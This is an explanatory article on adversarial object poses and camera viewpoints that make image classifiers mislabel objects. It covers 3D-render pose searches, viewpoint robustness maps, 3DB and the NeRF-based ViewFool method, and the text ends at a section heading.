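# Adversarial object poses and camera viewpoints in image classification

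## Object pose, camera viewpoint and image classification

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. Present-day classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. They do well on new photographs of the same kind, but often do worse when a familiar object is on its side or upside down, or when the camera views it from an odd angle. Researchers find such cases with programs that turn an object, or move a camera around it, until the classifier gives a wrong label. The result is called an adversarial pose, or an adversarial viewpoint if the camera moved. Neither term implies a particular cause for the error, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

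The usual example is a school bus from *Strike (with) a Pose*. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) rendered a 3D model of the bus in many poses and gave the images to Inception-v3, a classifier from Google. Inception-v3 labelled the bus in its usual pose "school bus" with a confidence of 1.0, the highest possible. It labelled the same bus "garbage truck" (0.99) after one turn and "punching bag" (1.0) after another. The researchers did the same with a motor scooter and a fire truck, and they also found photographs of real vehicles in odd poses that Inception-v3 misclassified.

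| Object | Usual pose | Turned | Turned another way | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | school bus 1.0 | garbage truck 0.99 | punching bag 1.0 | snowplow 0.92 |
| Motor scooter | motor scooter 0.99 | parachute 1.0 | bobsled 1.0 | parachute 0.54 |
| Fire truck | fire truck 0.99 | school bus 0.98 | fireboat 0.98 | bobsled 0.79 |

In *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, an article for a co-author's laboratory, Kunz (2019) describes the vehicles as turned from the side or pointing upwards. A self-driving car might get such a view just before a collision. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and Perin (2024) found the same weakness in networks newer than Inception-v3 and in most of the vision-language models (models that learn from images and text together) they tried. Gemini 1.5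 was the exception.

### What the classifier puts out

Inception-v3 receives a picture as a grid of pixels and computes a score for each of 1,000 classes. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the 1,000 probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability is the classifier's label, and that probability is its confidence. "Punching bag 1.0" means that the network assigned punching bag a probability that rounds to 1.0, and school bus a probability close to 0.

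Because the probabilities must add up to 1, such a network cannot abstain. It must distribute them over the 1,000 classes even when the picture resembles none of those classes. If no class receives a high probability, the low confidence serves as a kind of warning, but the network's confidence was not low for the bus.

In research on poses, "confidence" nearly always means the softmax output, which may not match the probability that the prediction is correct. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) define confidence as that probability in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A softmax output meets their definition only if the network is well calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the labels it gives at 0.9 are correct. A network that is well calibrated on ordinary photographs may not be well calibrated on images of overturned buses. Alcorn and colleagues count an error as high-confidence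 if the softmax output is at least 0.7.

The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web with labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The whole collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, but researchers mostly use "ImageNet" to mean the smaller set used in an annual competition. Mucsányi and colleagues report that this set has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, or roughly 1,300 per class, and 50,000 for validation. The classes include school bus, punching bag and snowplow.

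Inception-v3 gives the right label to 77.45% of ImageNet test photographs. Some of its errors occur because each photograph has only one label. If a picture of a desk with a screen and a coffee mug on it is labelled "desk", the output "screen" counts as an error. An error on a picture of a single bus against an empty background can't be explained this way.

### The six numbers of a pose

An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Three numbers give the position: how far the object is to the left or right, how far up or down, and how far away. The distance determines how large the object appears in the picture.

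Three angles give the orientation. For a bus that stands on a level road, they work as follows.

- Yaw turns it about a vertical axis, as when it rounds a corner. The wheels stay on the ground.
- Pitch raises or lowers its front, as on a hill. At 90 degrees the bus stands on end.
- Roll tips it sideways about its long axis. At 90 degrees it lies on its side, and at 180 degrees on its roof.

A point in the middle of the front bumper is five metres ahead of the centre of the bus. A yaw of 90 degrees puts it five metres to one side of the centre, at the same height. An upward pitch of 90 degrees puts it five metres above the centre. Roll hardly moves it, because it lies close to the roll axis.

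A computer applies the same operation to every corner point of the 3D model. Alcorn and colleagues write each rotation as a 3 × 3 matrix and the shift in position as a vector. If R, P and Y are the matrices for roll, pitch and yaw, and T is the shift, a point v moves to

v′ = Y P R v + T.

The matrix next to v acts first, so the bus rolls, then pitches, then yaws, then changes position. The order affects the final pose. A bus that rolls by 90 degrees and then yaws by 90 degrees lies on its side and faces sideways. If it yaws first and then rotates by 90 degrees about the line it originally pointed along, it stands on end.

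Photographs cover only a small part of this range. Most vehicles stand on their wheels, so photographs of them differ mainly in yaw and distance. Psychologists call the orientation in which people normally photograph an object its canonical pose.

### How a renderer makes the picture

Putting a real school bus in thousands of positions is impractical, so researchers use a renderer, a program that turns a 3D description of a scene into a 2D image. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a survey, treats a renderer as a mathematical function that takes the parameters of shape, material, camera and lighting as inputs and outputs an image. Alcorn and colleagues add a background image to the inputs.

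The shape is usually a mesh, a surface of small flat triangles that meet at their corners, called vertices. The school bus has 6,244 triangles. The renderer wraps flat images, called textures, around the mesh to add paint, windows and lettering. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, 2026) describes how a common type of renderer turns the mesh into an image. The renderer first converts each vertex's position into coordinates relative to the camera, then projects the vertices onto a flat image plane. Where several triangles cover the same spot, it keeps the one nearest to the camera. It then computes the colour of each visible point from the texture and the light, and lays the result over the background.

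The brightness that a lamp adds to a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction of the lamp and the line perpendicular to the surface, so a panel is brightest when it faces the lamp and gets no light from it when edge-on. Renderers usually add some ambient light, which reaches every surface equally, so that the far side of the object is not black.

Rendered images give researchers more control than photographs, since they can change only the roll angle, for instance, and keep everything else fixed. But the images are less realistic, a criticism that *PUG* (2023) makes of earlier studies with rendered objects, including that of Alcorn and colleagues. If Inception-v3 failed on these images because they were rendered, its errors would not be evidence about the effect of pose.

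Alcorn and colleagues checked whether their renders were reasonable substitutes for photographs. They rendered each of their 30 objects upright, at twelve yaw angles 30 degrees apart and at three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these pictures correctly, a better score than it gets on ImageNet's photographs. The score is partly due to selection, because they had bought about 100 3D models and kept those that looked most real and that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence. This selection does no harm for their purpose, because they wanted to start from objects that the classifier recognised. They also matched 56 photographs with renders of the same kind of object in the same pose, on the photograph's background, and Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same label in 71.43% of the pairs. The renders are therefore decent but imperfect substitutes for photographs.

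### Turning the object and moving the camera

A viewpoint is the position and orientation of the camera relative to the object. Like a pose, it takes six numbers to describe, and in the simplest case these carry the same information as the pose. *Projection and Viewing*, a chapter of a computer graphics textbook, gives the example of a house that faces the viewer. If the house turns by 90 degrees about a vertical axis, the viewer sees its left side. The viewer would see the same thing by going a quarter of the way round the stationary house in the opposite direction.

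OpenGL, the graphics library used by the main renderer of Alcorn and colleagues, has no camera. According to OpenGL's *Viewing and Transformations*, the eye is always at the origin, and programmers simulate moving the camera by moving the scene by the inverse transformation. If an object undergoes a motion A in front of a fixed camera, its point v moves to Av, whereas if the camera undergoes a motion C instead, the point's position in camera coordinates becomes C⁻¹v. The two views are the same if C is the inverse of A.

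Turning the whole scene is equivalent to moving the camera the opposite way, but researchers usually turn only the object. Suppose a lamp shines straight down on a bus. If the bus rolls onto its roof, the light falls on the chassis and wheels, and the roof is in shadow. If the camera turns over instead, the light still falls on the roof, and the picture is the ordinary one upside down. The bus has the same outline in both pictures but different shading. Moving the camera would produce the first picture only if the lamp moved with it.

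In OpenGL, a programmer can fix a light to the viewer, the world or the object. With a single object in the scene, only a light fixed to the world breaks the equivalence between turning the object and moving the camera. In the experiments of Alcorn and colleagues, the camera and an overhead lamp stayed still while the object turned. The discrepancy is fairly mild because, in most of their tests, the lamp had an intensity of 0.4 and the ambient light 1.0.

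A background also makes rotating the object different from rotating the camera. Rolling a bus over on a street leaves the road level, while rolling the camera tilts the road too. Alcorn and colleagues avoided this problem by using a plain grey background in the average colour of ImageNet's pixels. They also chose it because earlier work had shown that a classifier can sometimes identify an object from its surroundings after the object has been removed. For example, Mucsányi and colleagues note that highways often appear behind cars, so a highway can help a network predict "car" without using the car itself.

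To tell such influences apart, one has to vary them separately. One of the image sets in *PUG* does this with a game engine. Its 215,040 pictures cover every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. If a network recognises the elephant on a road but misses the same elephant in a museum, the background caused the error.

In practice, searches over the viewpoints of real objects cover only part of what searches over poses cover, because a camera cannot reach every viewpoint. A photographer can walk around a parked bus or fly a drone over it, but cannot photograph it from below, through the road. Viewpoint searches must also account for surroundings that change with the view.

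### Adversarial examples and the training distribution

The word "adversarial" comes from earlier research on images altered to fool classifiers. In the standard adversarial example, someone changes the pixels of an image too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier changes its label. In the best-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after such a change.

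Mucsányi and colleagues explain the method behind it, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker knows the network's internal weights and can therefore calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error. The attacker then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error. Each change is invisible on its own, but together they are enough to make the network misclassify the image. The technique still works on recent systems. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), small changes to a picture of a military tank lead a vision-language model to describe an ambulance.

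In statistical terms, the training photographs can be seen as a sample from a much larger population, the training distribution, which contains all the pictures that the same collection method might have produced. A new photograph of an upright bus at a bus stop is in-distribution, even if the network has never seen that bus. A picture is out-of-distribution if it comes from some other population, such as renders of a bus at random angles. Networks generally do well on in-distribution pictures but may not do well on others.

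The overturned bus fits neither heading neatly. Like the gibbon, it came from a deliberate search for errors, but nobody altered its pixels, and buses sometimes overturn in real life. Mucsányi and colleagues place the work of Alcorn and colleagues on the boundary between the two fields.

One view is that these pictures are ordinary adversarial examples, except that the attacker changes six pose parameters instead of thousands of pixel values. Others attribute the errors to missing data rather than an attack. They argue that people photograph buses upright, so ImageNet has few overturned ones, and that a network trained on enough of them would recognise them. Alcorn and colleagues raised this possibility, along with another, that the networks cannot handle even slight changes from familiar poses. If the second explanation is right, the fault lies partly in the networks or the way they learn,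 and some errors will remain however well the training pictures cover the pose.

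## Searching for misclassified poses with 3D models

Alcorn and colleagues treat the search for a misleading pose as an optimisation problem. Let w stand for the six numbers of a pose, and φ for the renderer's other inputs. The renderer R produces the image R(w; φ), and the classifier f gives each label a probability. If t is a wrong label, such as "snowplow" for the school bus, the task is to find the pose

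w* = argmax f_t(R(w; φ)),

which is the pose w at which the probability of "snowplow" is highest. Because φ stays fixed, the search can move and turn the bus but cannot repaint or bend it.

In practice the program minimises a loss, L = −log f_t, which leads to the same pose. The loss is 4.6 when the probability of "snowplow" is 0.01, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 0 when it is 1. A targeted search looks for one particular wrong label. An untargeted search is much easier because it accepts any wrong label.

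### From random guesses to gradients

The simplest method is random search. The program samples yaw, pitch and roll from the full circle, depth from a range 28 units long, and a horizontal and vertical position that keeps the object's centre in the picture. It then renders the object, records the classifier's label and repeats the process. This is practical because a pose has only six numbers and an ordinary renderer is several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one the researchers also tried.

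Depth had a large influence on the label in early runs, so they added a version of random search that narrows the depth first. It tries ten random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths and records the highest probability of the target label at each depth. A second random search then stays between the two best depths.

In both versions a near miss has no effect on the next guess. Gradient descent does use near misses, by starting from one pose and repeatedly shifting it in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each pose parameter, which an ordinary renderer doesn't supply. It gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle, so the colour jumps when the edge of the bus crosses the pixel.

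One remedy is to estimate the derivative by finite differences. The program renders the object twice, with one parameter slightly higher and then slightly lower, and compares the losses:

∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h.

Alcorn and colleagues set h to 0.001. After estimating all the derivatives, the program subtracts 0.001 times the gradient from the pose, and it does this 100 times.

Angles of 359 degrees and 1 degree describe almost the same orientation, but the numbers differ by 358. The researchers therefore store each angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), which returns to the same values after a full turn, and convert the pair back to an angle before rendering. The three position coordinates and three pairs make nine parameters, so each step takes 18 renders, two per parameter.

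The other remedy is a differentiable renderer. Alcorn and colleagues used one by Kato and colleagues, which replaces the jump in a pixel's colour with a linear transition. The program can then work backwards from the loss through the classifier and the renderer to obtain all the derivatives in one pass.

To compare the methods, the researchers picked the 50 wrong labels that random search had found most often for each object. They made 50 attempts at each label with each method. Every attempt began from a pose found by the depth-constrained search and ran for 100 iterations. The table gives medians over all pairs of object and target label.

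| Method | Attempts that reached the target label | Highest probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-constrained random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradient descent, finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient descent, differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The most sophisticated method did worst. Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. The linear transition only approximates how the picture changes, and a poor approximation can move the object in the wrong direction. To reduce the noise, they replaced the single rotation with a chain of 50, which helped, and they used this version for the 32% figure. They also tried six cameras at once, hoping that a part hidden from one would be visible to another, but the success rate fell from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat.

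According to the supplementary materials for *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), the 32% is not strictly comparable with the other two figures. The same light settings looked different in the two renderers, so the researchers adjusted the lights by eye. The differentiable renderer also lacked a step that divides a mesh into finer triangles, so they did this by hand, raising the average from 9,908 triangles per object to 147,849. The images still differed slightly, so some of the gap may come from them and not from the gradients. But finite differences also worked better in preliminary runs with the differentiable renderer alone, although the researchers published no figures for them.

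The gap between 78% and 92% may partly reflect the number of renders. If an iteration of random search is one new pose, as the description of the method suggests, 100 iterations take 100 renders, compared with 1,800 when using finite differences. The gradient probably helps, but random search might also succeed more often with 1,700 more renders. All three figures are for labels that random search had already reached often, so success with an arbitrary label would presumably be rarer.

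### How often random poses fail

For the main experiment, Alcorn and colleagues used untargeted random search on their 30 objects. Twenty were vehicles and the rest were things found near a street, such as a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. They sampled a million poses per object under each of three light settings and rendered them against the plain grey background, which gave 90 million pictures. Inception-v3's median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%, compared with 83.23% on the usual views. The paper's main claim, that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space, is based on this result.

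Accuracy varied widely around the median. It was 0.29% for the jeep, 3.48% for the school bus, 20.49% for the motor scooter and 49.88% for the umbrella. The mean, from the supplement's list, is 7.1%. Light made little difference in absolute terms. For the median object, accuracy in the best and worst light differed by 2.29 percentage points.

The errors were strikingly varied. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and 132 labels were common to all the objects. A bus was therefore mistaken for things that don't resemble one, even though its shape and paint never changed. Errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 still included 797 different labels, with a median of 240 per object.

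Most of the errors that make up the 97% were much less confident than the school bus's "punching bag" label, which had a confidence of 1.0. For a typical object, the median confidence was 0.21 when Inception-v3 was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. Low confidence would still be a poor way to detect errors, because rejecting every label below 0.5 would discard more than half of the right answers for a typical object, along with more than half of the wrong ones.

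These results also provide a baseline for search methods, the error rate on random poses. If 97% of random poses fool a classifier, an untargeted search that succeeds 97% of the time does no better than random sampling. A high success rate is informative only if random poses from the same range fool the classifier much less often.

### What the 97% depends on

The figure is an average over a range of poses, and the researchers chose the range. Distance matters most. They kept the object's centre within s of the middle of the picture, horizontally and vertically, where

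s = d tan(8.213°) ≈ 0.144 d

and d is the distance from the camera. The angle is half the camera's angle of view, so the visible frame is 2s wide, or about 0.289 d. At twice the distance the frame takes in twice the width, and an object fills half as much of it.

The paper does not give the camera's position for the main experiment. In the runs with the differentiable renderer, which the researchers set up to match the main ones closely, the object's distance from the camera ranged from 2 to 30 units. The main runs also spanned 28 units, so they probably covered the same distances. The supplement lists the number of triangles in each model but not its dimensions, so the table uses an imaginary object one unit wide, which nearly fills the frame at a distance of 4. The last column assumes an image 299 pixels wide, the standard input width for Inception-v3.

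| Distance | Width of the frame | Share of the width that the object fills | Object's width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 87% | 259 |
| 8 | 2.31 | 43% | 129 |
| 16 | 4.62 | 22% | 65 |
| 30 | 8.66 | 12% | 35 |

The 83.23% accuracy on usual views comes only from distances of 4, 6 and 8. The random poses were spread evenly over distances from 2 to 30, so in 79% of them the object was farther away, and looked smaller, than in any of the usual views. At a distance of 30, an object looks 13% as wide as at 4 and covers less than 2% of the area. Alcorn and colleagues did not test upright objects at a distance of 20 or 30. Some of the failures there may have nothing to do with rotation, since the correctly classified poses cluster near the camera.

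A longer range of distances would have lowered the measured accuracy further. If the object could recede to 58 units instead of 30, and Inception-v3 recognised nothing in the added part, its accuracy would drop from 3.09% to about 1.5% with no change to the network.

Distance can't explain everything, though. Distances from 4 to 8 make up one seventh of the range. Even if every correct answer for an object with the median accuracy came from that seventh, accuracy there would be only 7 × 3.09%, or about 22%, far below the 83% for upright objects at the same distances. The network can also recognise an object that looks small, as it did with the umbrella. Only 21% of the pictures were at distances up to 8, so Inception-v3 must have recognised the umbrella in more than a third of the rest.

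The researchers found a similar result when they mapped the classifier's answers for 15 four-wheeled vehicles, including fire trucks and cabs. They varied only pitch and roll, keeping each vehicle in the centre of the frame at a distance of about 5. Correct answers appeared only in small, isolated regions of the map. They report that the classifier got all 15 vehicles wrong in 83% of the sampled poses, apparently those on this map.

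Two other features of the range make the task harder than the phrase "random pose" suggests. Only the object's centre had to be in the picture, so at close range a large part of the object could lie outside the frame. Also, drawing yaw, pitch and roll evenly from the full circle does not produce an even spread of orientations, because at a steep pitch yaw and roll have almost the same effect. As a result, a bus points within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down in a third of draws, compared with 13% if all orientations were equally likely.

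The 97% figure is best read as specific to this range of poses. With a different range, accuracy still falls a long way when familiar objects are turned out of their usual pose, even when they are close to the camera.

### Sensitivity to a single change

Random poses differ from the usual pose in all six numbers. To measure the effect of each number separately, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses per object that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They changed one number at a time, drawing 100 new values for it from its full range. They recorded how often the label became wrong and the smallest change that made it wrong. The table gives medians.

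| Changed parameter | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Changes in yaw cause fewer misclassifications than changes in pitch or roll, as one would expect if the network had learned from photographs of upright vehicles. Sideways and vertical shifts cause the fewest, but they still make more than 40% of correct classifications wrong, in some cases probably because part of the object leaves the frame.

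The 8.02 degrees is the distance to the nearest error among 100 random tilts, and most tilts of that size do not cause an error. The tests also started from random poses that the classifier happened to get right, often with modest confidence, rather than from the usual pose. Many of these may have been on the edge of one of the small islands, and a bus seen squarely from the side may tolerate a larger tilt. Still, the test shows that a correct answer in one pose is weak evidence that the classifier will be right in poses quite close to it.

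### The check against photographs

To see whether real objects cause the same errors, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each object, and rendered their own 3D model of the object to match each photograph. When the photographs looked unlike those in ImageNet, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders. When they looked like ordinary ImageNet photographs, the network labelled about 45% of the renders correctly, even though it had misclassified the matching photographs.

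The 98.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because every photograph in the test had already been misclassified. The test therefore could not reveal renders that are misclassified when the matching photograph is classified correctly. Since so many random poses are misclassified, a render in an odd pose is also likely to be misclassified whether or not a matching photograph is.

As a second check, the researchers filmed a real mobile phone, pair of jeans, street sign and umbrella from various angles. Inception-v3 recognised all four in their usual poses but misclassified them in some unusual ones, at times with high confidence. The researchers selected the misclassified frames, so the films cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are.

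### Whole regions of failure

A search that returns single poses does not show whether each one is an isolated point or part of a large area of misclassified poses. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) searched for such areas in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They kept the object in the centre of the picture and moved only the camera, in a full circle around the object and from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead. Distance and cropping, which complicate the 97% figure, therefore have little effect on their results.

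They first mapped how viewpoint affects four classifiers, including Inception-v3. For each of 100 models from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, they rendered about 4,000 views, three degrees apart, and recorded the probability each classifier gave the correct label. Some maps contain what they call traps, regions where the classifier fails, surrounded by views it classifies correctly and confidently. In one example, a small change of viewpoint around a teapot reduces Inception-v3's confidence in the correct label from 100% to almost 0. Traps were most apparent for Inception-v3 and for complicated shapes such as a chair. They are a practical problem because someone who tests a few views on either side of a trap has no reason to suspect it.

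Maps are affordable for two angles but not for many parameters. With 180 values for each of eight parameters, a full map would need 180⁸, or about 10¹⁸, renders. Hamdi and Ghanem instead start from one viewpoint and grow a box around it. With a single angle u, the box is an interval from a to b. If f(u) is the probability of the correct label, their simplest method minimises

L = −∫ f(u) du + (λ/2)(b − a)²,

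with the integral taken from a to b. The first term rewards a wide interval with high probabilities. The second penalises width, since without it the interval would grow for ever. The upper end b moves outward as long as f(b) is greater than λ(b − a), and stops when the probability at the edge has fallen to that level. The lower end behaves in the same way. To find regions of failure, one puts 1 − f in place of f.

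This version tends to stop too soon. Two improved versions compare the inside of the box with a narrow band around it, looking for high probabilities inside and low ones outside. All three evaluate the classifier only at corners, so a box in eight dimensions has 256 corners to check instead of 10¹⁸ points, but they could miss a trap in the middle of a box.

Hamdi and Ghanem's robustness score is the average size of a box of reliable viewpoints as a share of the whole map. The table lists this score beside each network's ordinary error rate on ImageNet.

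| Network | Robustness score | ImageNet error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Inception-v3 makes the fewest errors on photographs but has the lowest robustness score. If the comparison is fair, accuracy on ordinary photographs does not predict how well a network handles a change of viewpoint. The choice of objects favours ResNet50, though, because Hamdi and Ghanem kept a 3D model only if a ResNet, either ResNet50 or a close relative, gave the correct label an average probability of at least 0.1. This does not affect the comparison of Inception-v3 with VGG-11 and AlexNet. A network that recognises an object from the front and back, but not in between, has two small boxes and a low score, so the score does not measure the share of viewpoints that a network gets right.

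Some holes remained when Hamdi and Ghanem averaged the maps over several networks. They suggest that ImageNet has few photographs from those angles, but they infer this from the maps and did not count the photographs. They used only renders, not photographs of real objects. People in their laboratory could identify the teapot from every angle.

### 3DB and the test in a real room

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman et al., 2021) turned this kind of search into a general tool for finding faults in image classifiers. Users supply 3D models and surroundings and choose what may vary, such as orientation, size, background or texture. They also choose how to search, for instance at random or over a regular grid. 3DB renders the scenes with the 3D graphics program Blender, runs the classifier on them and sorts the results by object and type of change. Leclerc and colleagues mostly measured average performance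 over many scenes and did not look for the worst one.

They tried it on ResNet-18, a network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and on objects from 16 classes, most of them small things such as a hammer, a lemon and a teapot. Accuracy depended heavily on orientation and size, but the effect varied by object. Turning a drill changed accuracy a great deal, while turning a tennis ball made little difference because it looks much the same from all sides. Alcorn and colleagues likewise found fewer errors on most of the balls they tried.

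Because 3DB records which part of an object's surface each pixel shows, Leclerc and colleagues could also colour each part of a 3D model by the network's accuracy when that part was visible. For a coffee mug, accuracy dropped when the inside was visible. They noticed that the mugs in ImageNet usually have coffee in them, while theirs was empty, so they filled it with various mixtures of coffee, water and milk and rendered it from angles that showed the inside. The predicted label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. With coffee in the mug, "coffee mug" was the likeliest answer; more water made "bucket" and "cup" more likely, and more milk made "pill bottle" more likely. Part of the apparent pose failure was therefore due to the contents. The mug is a weak example in one respect, since ResNet-18 recognised it in only 13.4% of pictures even in an easy pose on a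 white background.

Background and size also interact. ResNet-18 generally classified an orange correctly at twice its normal size, but failed when the enlarged orange was in front of one sunlit mountain landscape. Varying only the size or only the background would not have revealed this. Results on a plain grey background may therefore not hold in every real scene.

Leclerc and colleagues then searched in an accurate 3D model of a real room. They used 3DB to place virtual copies of real objects in realistic positions, and chose ten renders of each object, five that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five that it had not. They then photographed the real objects in the same positions in the room, using a phone app to help match them. The network was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases.

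Half of the renders were successes and half were failures, so guessing would give about 50% agreement. This makes the comparison a better test than the check on the 150 photographs, which began with failures only. Agreement was higher for the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, perhaps because reflections are hard to copy. The result applies to household objects in positions that a person can arrange in a room. For a bus on its roof, the evidence from real photographs is still the smaller and more selective set that Alcorn and colleagues collected.

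## Searching for misleading camera viewpoints of real objects

A search over the poses of a 3D model can only test objects that somebody has modelled, and the model may not match a real object. The school bus model used by Alcorn and colleagues, for instance, does not copy any particular bus. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) started from photographs of real objects instead. Their program of the same name uses about 100 pictures of an object from different sides to build a neural radiance field (NeRF), then searches the NeRF for camera viewpoints from which a classifier mislabels the object. Anyone who has the object can check the result by photographing it from those viewpoints.

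### How a NeRF turns photographs into new views

A NeRF has no triangles or textures. It is a function

F(x, d) = (c, τ)

that takes a point in space x and a viewing direction d, and returns a colour c and a density τ. The density is close to zero in empty air and high inside a solid object. The colour depends on the direction because a shiny surface looks different from different sides. A fairly simple neural network computes the function, and its weights hold everything that the program knows about the object's shape and appearance.

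To render a picture, the program follows a straight line, or ray, from the camera through each pixel into the scene and evaluates the network at N points along it. If δᵢ is the distance from point i to the next one, the colour of the pixel is

C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, with αᵢ = 1 − exp(−τᵢ δᵢ) and Tᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ τⱼ δⱼ).

Here αᵢ is the opacity of the stretch at point i, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. Suppose a ray crosses air and then meets the side of a bus. In the air τδ is 0, so α is 0 and those points add nothing. At the first point on the bus τδ is 1.6, so α is about 0.80 and this point supplies about 80% of the pixel's colour. If α is 0.90 at the next point, that point supplies 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%, and everything behind it supplies the remaining 2%.

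Fitting the NeRF uses the same calculation. The program renders a pixel of one of the photographs, squares the difference between the rendered colour and the true one, and adjusts the network's weights to make the difference smaller. This requires the camera's position for each photograph, which Dong and colleagues estimated from the photographs themselves with a program called COLMAP. A wrong shape that reproduces one photograph is unlikely to reproduce 100 taken from different sides, so the network ends up with a shape close to the real one. The photographs give it little information about parts of the object that none of them shows.

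### What ViewFool looks for

A viewpoint v consists of three camera angles and three shifts. In the main experiments the camera started 4 units from the object, and the search had these limits:

- yaw from −180 to 180 degrees
- pitch from −30 to 30 degrees
- roll from 20 to 160 degrees
- shifts of up to 0.5 units along two axes and up to 1 unit along the third.

Dong and colleagues limit the camera viewpoints so that people can still recognise the object. The combined shift is at most 1.22 units, which changes the distance to the object by less than a third. Distance therefore matters much less here than it did for the 97% figure of Alcorn and colleagues.

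A single misleading viewpoint would be hard to test, because nobody can hold a camera in exactly the planned position. ViewFool therefore looks for a probability distribution p(v) whose viewpoints are nearly all misleading. It maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ H(p(v)).

R(v) is the image that the NeRF renders from viewpoint v, f is the classifier, and y is the correct label. The loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y, so it is high when that probability is low. E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p. H is the entropy, −E[log p(v)], which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so with λ at 0 the best distribution would put all its probability on the viewpoint with the highest loss.

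A spread of viewpoints also offers some protection against flaws in the NeRF. Its images differ slightly from the real object, and a smudge in one of them might cause an error unrelated to the viewpoint. Dong and colleagues argue that such a flaw is unlikely to mislead the classifier over a range of views unless the search has optimised it to do so. They also expected the entropy term to keep the search from converging too early on a mediocre solution.

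Keeping the viewpoints within the limits takes a small trick. ViewFool draws six numbers u from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and converts them with

v = a tanh(u) + b,

where a is half the width of the permitted range and b its midpoint. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so v can never leave the range. For roll, a is 70 and b is 90. A u of 0 gives 90 degrees, 0.5 gives 122 degrees, and 3 gives just under 160.

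The search therefore adjusts only twelve numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of the six parts of the viewpoint. With so few numbers, the parts can only vary independently, and the viewpoints normally form a single cluster. If an object has two separate regions of misleading viewpoints, one run will usually find only one of them, so Dong and colleagues suggest several runs from different starting points. A compact cluster also can't extend across the point where yaw jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, because ViewFool, unlike the method of Alcorn and colleagues, does not store angles as cosines and sines.

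### Search gradients

A NeRF's renderer is differentiable, so ViewFool could in principle backpropagate from the loss to the viewpoint. But rendering a 400 by 400 pixel image with 128 points on each ray takes more than 20 million evaluations of the network, and the backward pass needs the intermediate results of all of them at once. Dong and colleagues estimate that this requires over 300 gigabytes of memory for one image.

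They used search gradients instead, a technique from the family of evolution strategies. It rests on the identity

∇E[L] = E[L · ∇ log N(u; μ, σ²)],

where N is the Gaussian density and ∇ the derivative with respect to μ and σ. The left side is the quantity that the search needs, the effect on the average loss of moving or widening the distribution. The right side contains no derivative of the renderer or the classifier. It needs only the loss for each sampled viewpoint and the derivative of the Gaussian, which has a simple formula.

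One update goes like this:

1. The program draws 50 sets of six random numbers, ε, from a standard Gaussian. It computes u = μ + σε for each set and converts u to a viewpoint.
2. It renders the 50 images, gives them to the classifier and records the losses.
3. It averages Lσε over the 50 samples and moves the mean in that direction. Viewpoints with a high loss pull harder than those with a low one.
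4. It averages Lσ(ε² − 1)/2 and changes the standard deviation accordingly. A high loss far from the mean widens the distribution, and a high loss close to the mean narrows it.
5. It adds the effect of the entropy term, which it can calculate exactly. This term favours a wider spread and pulls the mean away from the ends of the permitted range.

With only two samples, one at ε = 1 with a loss of 3 and one at ε = −1 with a loss of 1, the average of Lε would be (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the mean would move towards the sample that misled the classifier more. With 50 samples, the random errors from individual samples partly cancel out.

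ViewFool repeats the update 100 times, which takes 5,000 images per object. The search takes about 4.5 hours on one graphics card, after 6.5 hours to fit the NeRF. The method uses only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works on a classifier whose weights are secret.

### Results on 100 objects

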